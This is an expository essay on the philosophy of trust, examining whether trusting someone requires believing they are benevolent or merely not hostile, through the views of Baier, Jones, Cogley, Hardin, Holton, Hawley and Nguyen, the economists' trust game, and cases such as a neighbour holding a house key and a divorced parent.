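# Whether trusting another agent requires believing it is benevolent and not hostile

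## What trust is, and what it might require

Trust is the attitude of someone who lets something they care about depend on another person, with no guarantee that the other person will look after it. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists all study it, partly because so much joint activity depends on it and partly because misplaced trust can hurt people. For example, a woman going abroad for two weeks might give her neighbour her house key and ask him to water the plants and take in the post. She is the truster and he is the trustee, and until she comes home he can walk through her rooms, read her letters or copy the key.

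What she must believe about him for this to be trust is disputed. Perhaps she must believe that he wishes her well, or perhaps only that he wishes her no harm, which is a much weaker requirement. Or perhaps his feelings about her do not matter, as long as he does the watering.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is acting on the expectation that someone or something will behave in a certain way, whatever the reason for the behaviour. The traveller relies on her neighbour, but also on the lock, the roof and the timer that switches on the hall light at dusk. The philosopher Richard Holton, whom Carolyn McLeod quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, holds that to rely on something is to plan around the supposition that it will happen. A person can therefore rely on something while having doubts about whether it will happen.

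If the timer fails, the traveller will be annoyed. If the neighbour lets the plants die and throws a party in the traveller's living room, the traveller will feel more than annoyance. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance on this basis, since trust can be betrayed, or at least let down, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. According to McLeod, most philosophers since Baier have treated trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

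We can also merely rely on people without trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example from Katherine Hawley in which a colleague always packs too much lunch, and someone else gets used to eating the leftovers. If the colleague packs less one day, the other person goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint. Similarly, suppose the man next door sits at his front window most afternoons, and the traveller counts on this to deter burglars. If he spends the fortnight at his sister's instead, he hasn't wronged her. The key is different because she asked him and he agreed.

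Some experimental evidence reflects this difference. *Trust*, by Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa, describes studies by Bohnet, Zeckhauser and colleagues in which participants named the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would take a gamble. In one version another participant's choice decided the outcome, and in the other a lottery did, with the same payoffs. Participants demanded a 15% higher chance when a person was deciding. This gap is usually called betrayal aversion, and dislike of risk does not explain it, since the risk was the same. It is evidence that people mind a loss more when somebody chose it, but it does not show that this reaction defines trust.

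Several cases fit the betrayal test badly. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping that the gesture will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If the car comes back dented, the parents may be disappointed without feeling betrayed. If the neighbour misses the watering because he is in hospital, nobody would call that betrayal either. The philosopher Paul Faulkner also describes a less demanding kind of trust, predictive trust, which is relying on someone and believing that they will do what you are relying on them to do. Predictive trust can be disappointed but not betrayed. So the test identifies the standard case of trust but doesn't define trust. It is still adequate for the question about goodwill, because that question only arises where betrayal is possible, and the timer can't betray anyone.

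### Vulnerability, competence, willingness

McLeod writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that trusting others involves accepting vulnerability to them and relying on their competence and willingness.

The traveller is vulnerable because the neighbour could do damage and she could not stop him. She can reduce the risk by locking the study or putting her jewellery in the bank. But if she puts a camera in every room and watches the footage from the beach, it becomes hard to say that she trusts him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone trusts another person to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car the whole way. Buying insurance seems different, because a parent who takes out extra cover before lending a teenager the car has prepared for a loss without checking up on anybody. Exactly when precautions start to displace trust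 is an open problem.

Competence is relative to a task. One might trust a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after one's daughter, so philosophers usually write "A trusts B to do X" rather than "A trusts B". Goodwill is no substitute for competence, since a devoted neighbour can kill orchids by watering them every day.

Willingness can come from different motives. The man next door might water the traveller's plants because he is fond of her, because he said he would, because he wants her to feed his cat in August, or because he likes looking at her bookshelves. For some theorists, any motive will do if it lasts the fortnight. Others think that some motives turn trust into mere reliance, and the debate about goodwill is about which motives those are. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* included thinking well of others, "at least in certain domains",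 among the relatively uncontroversial conditions of trust. The current list omits this condition and includes reliance on the other's willingness.

Trust is the traveller's attitude. Trustworthiness is the neighbour's actual ability and willingness to do what she trusts him to do, and either can exist without the other.

### From goodwill to ill will

Goodwill, or benevolence, is a disposition to give weight to the truster's interests for the truster's sake. McLeod remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* that it could mean just a kindly feeling. Ill will, or hostility, is a disposition to harm the truster, or to treat the truster's loss as a gain. Indifference lies between the two, as when a neighbour does not care whether the traveller's plants live or die.

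Benevolence requires more than an absence of hostility, since an indifferent neighbour is neither hostile nor benevolent. Someone who believes a neighbour is benevolent has therefore normally ruled out hostility, but can rule out hostility without having any opinion about benevolence. This is a simplification, because real neighbours can be fond and resentful at once. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council, likewise describe a feeling of the other's benevolence as a "stronger form" that supports the belief in harmlessness, in a passage reproduced in the InterPARES Trust terminology database.

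Writers on trust often don't separate believing that someone is benevolent from believing that they are not hostile. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, for whom trusting someone means thinking it probable enough that they will do something "beneficial or at least not detrimental to us". This phrase combines a higher standard, benefit, with a lower one, the absence of harm. Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa use the higher standard, defining trust as including a belief that the other will act to our benefit and will not take advantage of us. In *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, lending someone the car keys means relying on their "competence, goodwill, and good sense".

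Gambetta's phrase also concerns only what the trustee does, not why. A neighbour without ill will may still do harm. If he has debts and she has left a laptop on the desk, he may take it for the money, without wishing to hurt her or thinking about her loss. Conversely, a man who cannot stand her may tend the plants perfectly because the whole street would hear about it if he did not. Believing that someone is not hostile is therefore one reason to expect no harm, but it is seldom the whole reason.

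How much indifference matters depends on what she asks of him. If she only wants him to keep a spare key in his drawer, an indifferent man who leaves other people's things alone will do. If she wants him to water the tomatoes twice a day in a heatwave, something has to motivate him, and if it isn't goodwill, it will have to be a promise, a payment or a habit of keeping his word.

Trust may involve more than belief. Lahno (2004), in *Three Aspects of Interpersonal Trust*, separates a behavioural, a cognitive and an affective aspect. In this case, these are handing over the key, what the traveller believes about the neighbour, and how she feels about his having it. Lahno finds hardly any disagreement about the behaviour, but some about whether belief or feeling is more fundamental. Affective trust is a feeling that one is safe with the other and that the other is well disposed. Baier, in *Trust*,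 observes that people notice it most easily when it is missing, for instance when they move from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one.

### Distrust and the absence of trust

The traveller has no view of the family who moved in across the road last week. She would not give them her key, but she does not distrust them either. Karen Jones, whom McLeod quotes in the *Notes to Trust*, calls trust and distrust "contraries but not contradictories", meaning that nobody can both trust and distrust a person about the same matter, but one can do neither. Most philosophers accept this, though Faulkner dissents.

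Distrust is a negative expectation about another's motives or competence, which is different from choosing not to rely on them. The man next door will probably be grateful if he finds out that the traveller passed him over because he has newborn twins, but hurt or angry if he finds out that she thought he would go through her drawers. Distrust need not involve suspecting ill will. She may simply think him careless, a case Hawley uses against theories built on goodwill. Castelfranchi and Falcone make a related point against economists who reduce trust to a probability, arguing that distrust is suspicion and a poor opinion of somebody as well as a low estimate of success. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini's *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust* later treats distrust, mistrust and lack of trust as separate notions for formal analysis.

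Because of this gap, the weaker of the two candidate requirements could mean either that a truster must not believe the other is hostile, or that she must believe the other is not hostile. The traveller meets only the first requirement, because she has no beliefs about the new family, not even tacit ones. An argument that trust is incompatible with suspicion supports only the first requirement, and the second needs a further argument.

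### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that trust requires a belief in goodwill can be about what trust is, when it is justified, or how it usually comes about. The same goes for the claim that trust requires the weaker belief that the other agent is not hostile.

If the claim is about what trust is, then believing that the other agent is benevolent and not hostile is part of trusting them. On this reading, a traveller who hands over the key without that belief has gambled, or merely relied on someone, but has not trusted them. One convincing case of trust without the belief would refute the claim, so the evidence consists of cases and careful judgements about whether they are trust. Therapeutic trust and trust in strangers are obvious candidates. McLeod calls trust "plausible" when its basic conditions are present, and her example of their absence is people who feel only antagonism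 towards one another.

On the reading about justification, the traveller could trust the neighbour without believing in his goodwill, but she would be unreasonable to do so. This reading depends on whether his record, his reputation, what he stands to lose and similar evidence can give her good enough grounds for expecting him to do what she trusts him to do, without any belief about his feelings. McLeod separates justified trust, which is rational given the evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in a trustworthy person. Trust in a burglar who has excellent references can be justified without being well grounded.

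On the causal reading, people mostly come to trust those they believe to be well disposed, and would not have trusted them otherwise. This is a question for experiments and surveys. An early example is Morton Deutsch's 1958 experiment, which Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa describe. Deutsch used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better still by defecting when the other cooperates. He told some participants to care about the other player's welfare as much as their own, and others to try to come out ahead. He counted cooperation as trust, and found it in 89% of the first group and 12.5% of the second. However, he reported no check that participants had adopted the attitudes he assigned. His instructions also concerned participants' own attitudes toward their partners, so they were at best an indirect way to change what participants believed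 about their partners' attitudes.

Evidence for one reading of "requires" does not support another. Suppose nine in ten travellers give their keys only to people they think are kind. The tenth, who gives hers to a neighbour without believing he is kind, may still trust him and have excellent reasons to.

### The claims to be tested

The belief that the other is no threat has a place in a larger picture, made up of three claims:

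1. Trust includes a belief that the other is no threat.
2. Trust produces trust in return.
3. An artificial agent can make use of both without being naive, that is, without trusting beyond the evidence or exposing itself to a loss it would not knowingly accept.

Castelfranchi and Falcone combined these claims around 2000, in work on software agents that delegate tasks to one another. They wanted the agents to form beliefs about each other's abilities and intentions, and to weigh the risk before relying on another agent.

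The claim about trust in return needs some care, because being given the key might affect the neighbour in two ways, and either could easily happen without the other. He might water the plants more conscientiously because she has trusted him, which is trust responsiveness. Or he might come to trust *her* and leave his own key with her when he goes away, which is reciprocal trust.

### The trust game

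Economists study these effects with the trust game, also called the investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced. Two anonymous players each hold 10 units of money. The sender passes any part of this to the receiver, and the experimenter triples it on the way. The receiver then decides how much to send back, and that money is not tripled. Here is one round:

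| Stage | Sender holds | Receiver holds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| Sender passes 5, receiver gets 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Receiver returns 7 | 12 | 18 |

Both finish better off than they began. In general, if the sender passes *s* and the receiver returns *r*, the sender ends with 10 − *s* + *r* and the receiver with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. The sender gains only if *r* is larger than *s*, and the rules don't require the receiver to return anything. According to EconPort's *Investment Game*, if both players care only about their own money, and both know it, the receiver will keep everything. The sender foresees this and passes nothing, and both stay at 10. Real players mostly do otherwise, and the sample round is close to how they actually play. In the original experiment, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, senders who passed $5 got back $7.17 on average. The players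 met only once and never learned who the other was, so neither reputation nor fear of punishment can explain why receivers returned money.

The amount passed is an imperfect measure of trust, since a sender may just be generous. Experimenters can check for this with a version in which the receiver cannot return anything, so whatever the sender passes is a gift.

The game also gives reason to doubt that ruling out hostility is enough for trust. A receiver who is indifferent to the sender keeps all 15 units and leaves the sender with 5, which is as bad for the sender as anything a hostile receiver could do.

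## The case that trust requires believing in goodwill

Baier made the best-known argument for this view in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), where she asked what separates trusting people from merely relying on them. One of her examples is a shop where somebody has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying there and count on the new security guards to scare off poisoners. They still rely on the people around them, or at least on those people's fear of the guards, but in Baier's view they no longer rely on other people's goodwill.

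### Baier's argument

Baier treats trusting as a kind of entrusting, an idea she takes from John Locke. One person lets another look after something she cares about, which might be her child, her health or her stamp collection. Baier does not number her steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can look after everything she cares about by herself, so she has to let other people near it.
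2. Looking after something takes judgement, so she has to leave them some discretion.
3. People with discretion over a thing can harm it, and can pass the harm off as an honest mistake.
4. Threats and habits give her little protection, because they secure only the conduct that she can foresee and check.
5. She therefore depends on their goodwill.

A reader of Baier's draft doubted the claim about discretion, objecting that a child whose mother sends him to the corner to post a letter has none. Baier replied that in Washington the authorities seal the mailboxes on Inauguration Day, and a child who finds the box shut has to work out that he should bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge. In the 1991 Tanner Lectures, Baier describes a man who has told his bank to send a relative the same flowers every birthday, so that she can count on getting them even though nobody is thinking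 about what would please her.

An example about a marriage supports the claim about threats. A husband leaves the children's upbringing to his wife, who would lose her home and the children if he caught her working against him. If he concludes that only fear keeps her to her duties, Baier thinks he no longer trusts her and is merely relying on his power to threaten her. If he is sensible, he will leave her almost no discretion, because she could use it to work against him unseen. The Tanner Lectures reverse the roles in the example. A wife who controls the money and has reliable spies can count on her husband's fidelity without trusting him.

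The argument's last step is its weakest. The earlier steps show that a truster needs the other person to care about doing the thing well when nobody is looking. Goodwill would supply that, but so might conscience or pride in one's work. Baier describes a child who feels less loved than she would like, but who can see that her parents care about her health and success because they are proud or want to perpetuate the family name. Baier says the child can have good reason to be confident of her parents' trustworthiness in these matters. If so, the argument shows only that the trustee needs a motive for looking after the right thing, and goodwill is one of several.

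### "Possible but not expected"

As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another's "possible but not expected ill will ...". It is hard to tell from this how much a truster has to believe. "Not expected" leaves open whether she must believe that there is none or must merely not believe that there is any. The words in brackets also extend the condition from hostility to indifference. That makes four possible conditions:

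| | Ill will | Lack of goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| She does not expect it | She has no belief that he is hostile | She has no belief that he is hostile or indifferent |
| She expects there to be none | She believes he is not hostile | She believes he has goodwill |

Only the bottom-right cell contains a belief in goodwill. The traveller has no view of the new family across the road, and so meets both conditions in the top row with regard to them.

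Baier also writes that a truster shows confidence that others will not take the opportunity to harm her, which belongs in the bottom row. But three of her other remarks suit the top row better. When the municipal plumber comes to clear her drains, she takes for granted his expertise and his "lack of ill will". She wants her account to cover babies, who trust their parents before they can have any articulate opinion of them. And Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, denies having meant that a truster must think about possible betrayals.

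In the Tanner Lectures, Baier says that trust includes a belief, usually implicit, in the other's goodwill and competence. In her 1986 paper, she leans towards this stronger condition but doesn't quite commit to it. Her condition there for *reasonable* trust is looser still. It requires only good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill or, failing that, the absence of good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference.

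Baier argues that even trusting strangers can mean putting our safety in their care, in a very weak sense of "care". Strangers look like the best case for the weaker condition, because we seem to trust them merely to leave us alone. For example, a woman going into dark library stacks glances at the few people there, judges that they aren't dangerous, and carries on. Baier thinks "leave her alone" doesn't quite describe what she trusts them to do, because she would thank one of them for shoving her out of the way of toppling books.

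That is a good reason not to equate trust with an expectation of non-interference, but a weak reason to think that the woman must believe in the strangers' goodwill. Baier herself says that the rescue is more than the woman had trusted them to do. A man who kept reading while the shelf fell might be behaving badly, but he would not have betrayed her trust. In this case, believing that nobody means her harm seems to be enough for trust.

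Some of Baier's examples do not seem to require even that belief. Soldiers who put out a white flag trust the enemy not to shoot, though they know the enemy bears them ill will. She also allows that a husband and wife may sensibly go on trusting each other while each suspects the other would be willing to do harm if they could get away with it. What matters for the husband is his confidence that the motives on his side will outweigh the others. A truster can therefore expect some ill will, provided she does not expect it to decide the matter at hand.

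### Jones's definition

Karen Jones gave the goodwill view its most influential later form in 1996. She defined trust as optimism that another's goodwill and competence will extend to the area in which one deals with them, along with the expectation that the other will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". Cogley quotes this definition in *Trust and the Trickster Problem* and then tries to improve it.

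On this account, the traveller who leaves her key next door is optimistic that the neighbour is well disposed towards her and knows how to water a plant. She also expects that if he is tired on Thursday evening, the thought that she is counting on him will help motivate him to do the watering.

Jones added this expectation because you can believe in someone's goodwill without trusting them. One of her reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people sometimes don't want others to trust them. If a colleague you barely know starts confiding in you about her marriage, you probably mind that she has begun to count on you, not that she thinks you are kind. General kindness may not be enough for trust either, since a man who is kind to everybody may give no special thought to a particular person's dependence on him.

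A trusted person can sometimes let other considerations outweigh the thought that someone is counting on them. If the neighbour skips the watering to drive his mother to hospital, the trust in him was not misplaced. But Cogley quotes Jones as saying that one would not trust a person who always considered that thought and reliably let something else override it.

This definition needs a broad notion of competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer who truly cares about the women who work for him, and who keeps difficult tasks away from them because he thinks they would find the work frustrating. The women can see that he means well but still may not trust him, so this looks like a case of goodwill without trust. Jones can reply that he lacks competence, which for her includes moral skills such as knowing what it means to be caring. The reply seems right, and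 it also covers Baier's babysitter, who means well but misunderstands what the parents entrusted to him when he decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it.

### The confidence trickster

Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster can rely on your goodwill without trusting you. If he is right, relying on goodwill is not sufficient for trust.

Cogley uses the example of Bernard Madoff, the American financier who paid earlier investors with money from later ones. Cogley imagines Madoff telling a woman that he has raised nearly all the capital for a splendid deal, and that everyone will miss the opportunity unless she joins in. She is good-hearted and likes to help. Madoff believes that she wishes him well, that she can invest, and that the thought of his counting on her will move her. He therefore meets all of Jones's conditions for trust, but he does not trust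 her. If she turns him down, he may be disappointed and will look for somebody else, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed.

Baier could answer that Madoff has not entrusted anything to this woman. He wants her money, and the less judgement she exercises, the better for him. That answers the simple version of the case, but suppose he also asks her to bring in her friends however she thinks best. She now has discretion over something he cares about a great deal, and he still seems to be using her.

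Betrayal and disappointment can both come with anger, sadness or disgust, so these emotions do not distinguish them. Cogley's solution starts from the suggestion that a person who feels betrayed is upset at the rupture of an important relationship. Friends, partners, parents and children owe one another goodwill, which is why someone whose friend has slighted her can ask, "Aren't we friends?"

He concludes that a truster believes she can count on the other's goodwill and competence in some area, because the other will be favourably moved towards her. She also believes that their relationship entitles her to that goodwill. Madoff lacks this second belief, because he is only posing as a friend and knows that the woman owes him nothing.

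This gives the right answer about Madoff, but Cogley's final definition is worded too broadly. A man who is swindling his sister may sincerely believe that she owes him goodwill because she is his sister, and he may be counting on that goodwill to get at her savings. By the final definition he trusts her, since it requires only that he think he is entitled to her goodwill. Earlier in the paper, Cogley says that the truster feels entitled to rely on goodwill "in a certain domain of interaction". This narrower wording solves the problem, because the brother can hardly think that his sister owes him goodwill in the matter of his own fraud.

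The entitlement does not have to be real. Cogley discusses a man who cheats on his partner and trusts the partner not to cheat. The man has lost his claim to fidelity but thinks he still has it, so his trust is unreasonable.

Cogley has more trouble with a dry cleaner who returns a customer's new shirt with a tear in it. People say they trust their dry cleaners, though they aren't friends with them. Cogley replies that the customer will probably feel angry disappointment rather than betrayal, in which case this isn't the kind of trust he is analysing. If she does feel betrayed, she must have come to see the cleaner as more than somebody she does business with, perhaps after years of swapping family news. The reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call trust, probably including trust in Baier's plumber and in the stranger who gives directions in a foreign city.

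The dry cleaner example also raises a doubt about whether trust requires goodwill. Madoff does not count as trusting the woman because he has no claim on her, and her goodwill is the same whether he has one or not. Once the account includes the truster's claim, it is no longer obvious that the claim must be to goodwill. The customer thinks the cleaner owes her a clean, undamaged shirt, and she may not care how he feels about her. Katherine Hawley's account keeps a commitment of this sort and leaves goodwill out. So Cogley defends the goodwill view against the trickster example, but his defense also makes goodwill look easier to leave out.

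### The separated parent

Separated parents can trust each other with their children while wishing each other ill. Suppose that after a vicious divorce, a man would be delighted if his ex-wife lost her job, and she knows it. Every other weekend she leaves their six-year-old daughter with him and doesn't worry. If she learned that he had left the girl alone in the flat and gone to a bar, she would feel betrayed as well as frightened. By the usual test she trusts him, although she believes he bears her ill will. The case therefore counts against requiring her to believe that he is not hostile, as well as against requiring her to believe that he is benevolent, if both requirements concern his attitude towards *her*.

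A defender can reply that the goodwill may be towards the child. The mother is counting on the father's love for his daughter, not on his habits or his fear of the family court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view in this broader way, as requiring goodwill towards the truster, towards whomever or whatever she has entrusted, or both. This version fits Baier's remark that the best reason for confidence in another's care of something is that it is a common good, one that both people value.

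This is a good reply for children, but it is less convincing for entrusted things that have no interests of their own, such as a stamp collection. If the traveller's neighbour cannot stand her but loves orchids, he will look after hers well, yet it is a stretch to say that he has goodwill towards anyone. A defender who says he does is using "goodwill" to mean caring about the thing one has agreed to look after. That is close to willingness, which nearly everyone already accepts as a condition of trust.

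Love for the child may not be enough for trust either. Baier imagines an old-fashioned father who finds out that his wife is bringing up their daughters to topple patriarchs. He stops trusting her even though she loves them, because her goals for them conflict with his and she is prepared to sacrifice his concerns to hers.

The divorced mother's trust also depends on whether she expects her former husband's resentment to affect their daughter. Some parents use their children to hurt each other, and if she expected him to do that, she could not leave the girl with him so calmly. She can trust him while believing he is hostile to her, as long as she does not expect his hostility to change how he treats the girl. The case therefore rules out the general form of the weaker requirement, but not a limited form of it.

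### The doctor who dislikes her patient

In another well-known case, from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, a patient trusts a doctor despite knowing that she dislikes him. Suppose he is rude, turns up late and argues about every prescription, and he can tell that the doctor finds him unbearable. He still trusts her to read his scan properly.

The obvious reply is that you can dislike people and still wish them well. The doctor may dread the patient's appointments and still want him to recover for his own sake. Whether this counts as goodwill depends on what the word means, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some take goodwill to be a moral motive. The doctor has no goodwill if it is just the kindly feeling McLeod has in mind, but she may have plenty if it is a disposition to give weight to the patient's interests for his sake.

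The case must be harsher to avoid this reply. Suppose the doctor does not care at all what happens to this man, but reads his scan carefully because that is her job and she is proud of doing it well. It seems that he can still trust her if he knows this, although it is less clear that he would feel betrayed, and not just angry, if she were careless. Cogley might treat him like the customer with the torn shirt.

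A defender may say that the doctor has goodwill within her role. She is committed to the man's interests as her patient, but not to his interests outside the surgery. Baier leaves room for this when she observes that people take it for granted that others will do their jobs, and that a standard occupation creates some trust in whoever holds it. Jones's 1996 account does too, since she allows goodwill to rest on conscientiousness as well as on benevolence or friendly feeling.

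Baier might say that goodwill within a role adds discretion to conscientious work. She imagines a friend who promised to help her move house, and who arrives saying he has left his suddenly ill mother to look after herself because he couldn't break his promise. Baier would accept no more promises from him. She takes such cases to show that even promises involve some trust in the other's goodwill. But the friend's problem is poor judgement. If anything, he gave too much weight to the person he had made the promise to. A doctor with good judgement and high standards might notice that her patient cannot swallow large pills, and prescribe something else, without caring about him personally.

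Baier also tests whether a trust relationship is morally decent by asking whether it could survive each party's knowing what the other is relying on. A wife who learns that her husband is relying on her fear will look for ways to escape his power. Someone who learns that others are relying on her love, her concern for a common good or her professional pride will probably not behave any worse for knowing it. The test concerns the morality of trust and not its definition. Still, Baier groups professional pride with love, which suits the doctor's case, although a proud professional may not wish her client well.

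### How much "goodwill" can cover

Each reply saves the goodwill view by broadening the meaning of "goodwill". The table shows the results for the two cases. It uses the harsher version of the doctor case, in which she does not care about her patient at all.

| What counts as goodwill | Separated father | Indifferent but conscientious doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly feeling towards the truster | No | No |
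| Giving weight to the truster's interests for the truster's sake | No | No |
| The same concern, for the truster or for someone in the trustee's care | Yes | No |
| Any of these, or conscientiousness | Yes | Yes |

The claim that trust requires a belief in goodwill is interesting if "goodwill" is given one of its narrow meanings, but it then appears to be false. The widest meaning makes the claim compatible with both cases, but much less informative. Jones herself came to worry about this, warning in 2012 that so broad a notion becomes "a meaningless catchall that merely reports the presence of some positive motive", which may not even be directed at the truster (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

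"Meaningless" is slightly too strong, because even the widest version of this view excludes some motives, such as fear of punishment and habits that have nothing to do with the truster. A woman whose employer treats her decently only because he fears a lawsuit can rely on him, but on this view she does not trust him. This puts the view in real disagreement with writers such as Russell Hardin, who base trust on self-interest.

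The widest version no longer requires a belief in benevolence. The patient can satisfy it completely while thinking, "She doesn't care whether I live or die, but she is conscientious." He still needs some view of why the doctor will do her work properly, and even this requirement may be too strong. Jones remarked in 2004, citing Simon Blackburn, that people are often content to trust while knowing little about the other's psychology, supposing only that it is good enough to get the job done.

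## Accounts of trust that do without goodwill

If people can trust each other while knowing little about each other's motives, goodwill may not belong in a definition of trust. According to Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams held that trust in its most basic sense is a willingness to rely on someone to act in certain ways. The truster has to expect the other person to have some motive for acting that way, but any motive will do, including fear of punishment.

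By this standard, the husband in Baier's example trusts the wife he controls with threats, as long as he relies on her willingly. Many philosophers find that hard to accept and want a further condition. Russell Hardin, Richard Holton, Katherine Hawley and C. Thi Nguyen each propose one that does not mention goodwill.

### Hardin: the trustee's own interest

Hardin, a political scientist, thought that we trust people when we think it is in their own interest to take our interests seriously. He called this encapsulated interest, because the trustee's interests come to contain the truster's. In a passage reproduced in the InterPARES Trust database, he explains where the trustee's interest comes from: "You value the continuation of our relationship". A mechanic who does not care about a customer at all still has his own reason to make sure her brakes work if he wants her to come back next year.

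Hardin used Immanuel Kant's famously regular walks to show how trust differs from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours could tell the time by him and rely on him as they relied on a clock. But to trust him to walk past, Hardin argued, they would have had to think that he had their interests at heart when he decided to take his walk, and they knew he didn't. Having their interests at heart, in Hardin's sense, doesn't require goodwill. If the neighbours had paid Kant to pass at eight each morning, and he had wanted the payments to continue, they could have trusted him to do it.

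The account works well for people who know little about each other beyond where their interests lie, but badly when they will not meet again. Faulkner objects that the trustee has this interest only while the relationship continues, and that the account has trouble even with a long relationship if both sides know when it will end. Suppose the mechanic will retire after the customer's tenth visit. On that visit he has no future business to protect, so she has no reason to trust him. Both can foresee this, so he has no reason to do good work on the ninth visit either, since it will not win him her trust on the tenth. The same reasoning applies to the eighth visit and to each one before it.

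Real people are less suspicious than that. Faulkner notes that players who send money in a one-round trust game even think the receiver ought to cooperate in return. If Hardin replied that these players gamble on each other without trusting each other, he would have to say the same about a tourist who follows a stranger's directions, which most people would call trust.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different problem with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He values the relationship and looks after most of their interests, but if they knew why, they would not call him trustworthy. Hardin has a partial reply, since his definition covers only "the relevant matter", so the women could trust their employer to pay them on time without trusting him in general. Still, they would probably feel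 wronged if they learned his reason for paying them on time, and Hardin does not explain why.

Some critics think Hardin has not described trust at all. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argued that this "cognitive" kind of trust is ultimately no different from knowledge and power. Henry Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, replies that Becker oversimplifies considerably. Hardin's account excludes at least some cases of power, since a man who obeys only because he fears a beating need not value the relationship.

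### Holton: readiness to feel betrayed

Baier had used betrayal as a sign that trust was present, and in 1994 Holton made it part of the definition of trust. In his view, trusting someone to do something means relying on them to do it while being ready to feel betrayed if they don't and grateful if they do. He called this taking a participant stance towards them. The idea comes from P. F. Strawson, who contrasted treating people as partners in a relationship, whom we can resent or thank, with treating them as objects to manage.

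Holton's example is a drama exercise in which a student stands in a circle of classmates, closes her eyes and lets herself fall, and they catch her. She can decide to trust them even if she hasn't made up her mind whether they will catch her, let alone whether they like her. Banu, in *Whom Do We Trust?*, lists Holton among the philosophers who think we can trust at will.

Holton's definition depends heavily on the truster's reactions, which can be unreasonable. Suppose one of Kant's neighbours relied on him and took it personally whenever he stayed in bed. She was ready to feel betrayed, so by this definition she trusted him, although he owed her nothing. Holton could reply that her readiness was inappropriate. That seems right, but he would then have to explain what makes such readiness appropriate, and that explanation might define trust better than the readiness does.

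Distrust is also difficult to explain on Holton's account. The traveller takes a participant stance towards her neighbour, since she can resent or thank him, and she does not rely on him to paint her fence. But she does not distrust him about the fence, so distrust must be something other than taking a participant stance towards someone without relying on them.

### Hawley: commitments

Hawley built her account around this problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. The neighbour has no commitment to paint the traveller's fence, so the traveller neither trusts nor distrusts him to do it. Kant had no commitment to his neighbours either. The trustee's motive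 is irrelevant on this account, so a patient can trust a doctor who does not care about him.

Commitments need not be promises. Hawley varies her example of the colleague who packs too much lunch by supposing that the two colleagues enjoy eating together regularly. One describes her plans for the next day, and the other says how much he is looking forward to it. She hasn't promised him anything, but if she brings no lunch, he can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology.

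This makes it important to know what counts as a commitment. In *Trust and Distrust*, the opening chapter of her 2019 book, Hawley explains commitment but does not explicitly define it. If it covers only promises and similar undertakings, she may have to deny that we trust strangers not to attack us. If it covers everything we may reasonably expect of each other, it becomes as broad as "goodwill" did when philosophers stretched it to include conscientiousness. It must also exclude threats. A gangster who has sworn to burn down a shop is in some sense committed to doing it, and the owner may rely on this when she moves her stock out, but she does not trust him to burn it down. Hawley presumably needs a commitment to the truster, which the truster could release the other person from.

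Hawley's definition of distrust also seems too broad. Suppose the neighbour has promised to water the plants again next August, but the traveller's sister will be staying in the house and will do it anyway. The traveller believes that the neighbour has a commitment but does not rely on him to meet it. By Hawley's definition she distrusts him, though she thinks nothing bad of him. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, also argues against Hawley's account but suggests a way to fix it. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, denies that trust is a form of reliance. That would help here, because the traveller seems to trust both her neighbour and her sister although she needs only one of them.

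### Nguyen: not asking the question

Hardin, Holton and Hawley all write about trust in people or groups of people. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that extends to objects. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. We can trust a friend this way, but also a climbing rope, our own legs or the ground.

A man walking on firm ground thinks about other things. If he has to cross a muddy field full of gopher holes, he examines the ground before each step. He relies on the ground in both places, because he puts his weight on it, but he trusts only the firm ground. If the mud gives way, he is glumly disappointed, but if the firm ground collapses, he is shocked and may well say that it betrayed him. Nguyen thinks trust depends on a general disposition not to question, which can be stronger or weaker, so a moment's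 doubt does not end trust.

This account does not require goodwill, since the ground has no attitude towards anybody. Nguyen rejects the objection that people who trust a rope really trust its manufacturer. He replies that a climber with an old rope wonders whether it is still sound after everything it has been through, not what its manufacturer intended. He explains the feeling of betrayal by comparing the rope to a part of the body. We use trust to make outside things part of our own activity, so their failure feels much like our memory failing or our hands shaking.

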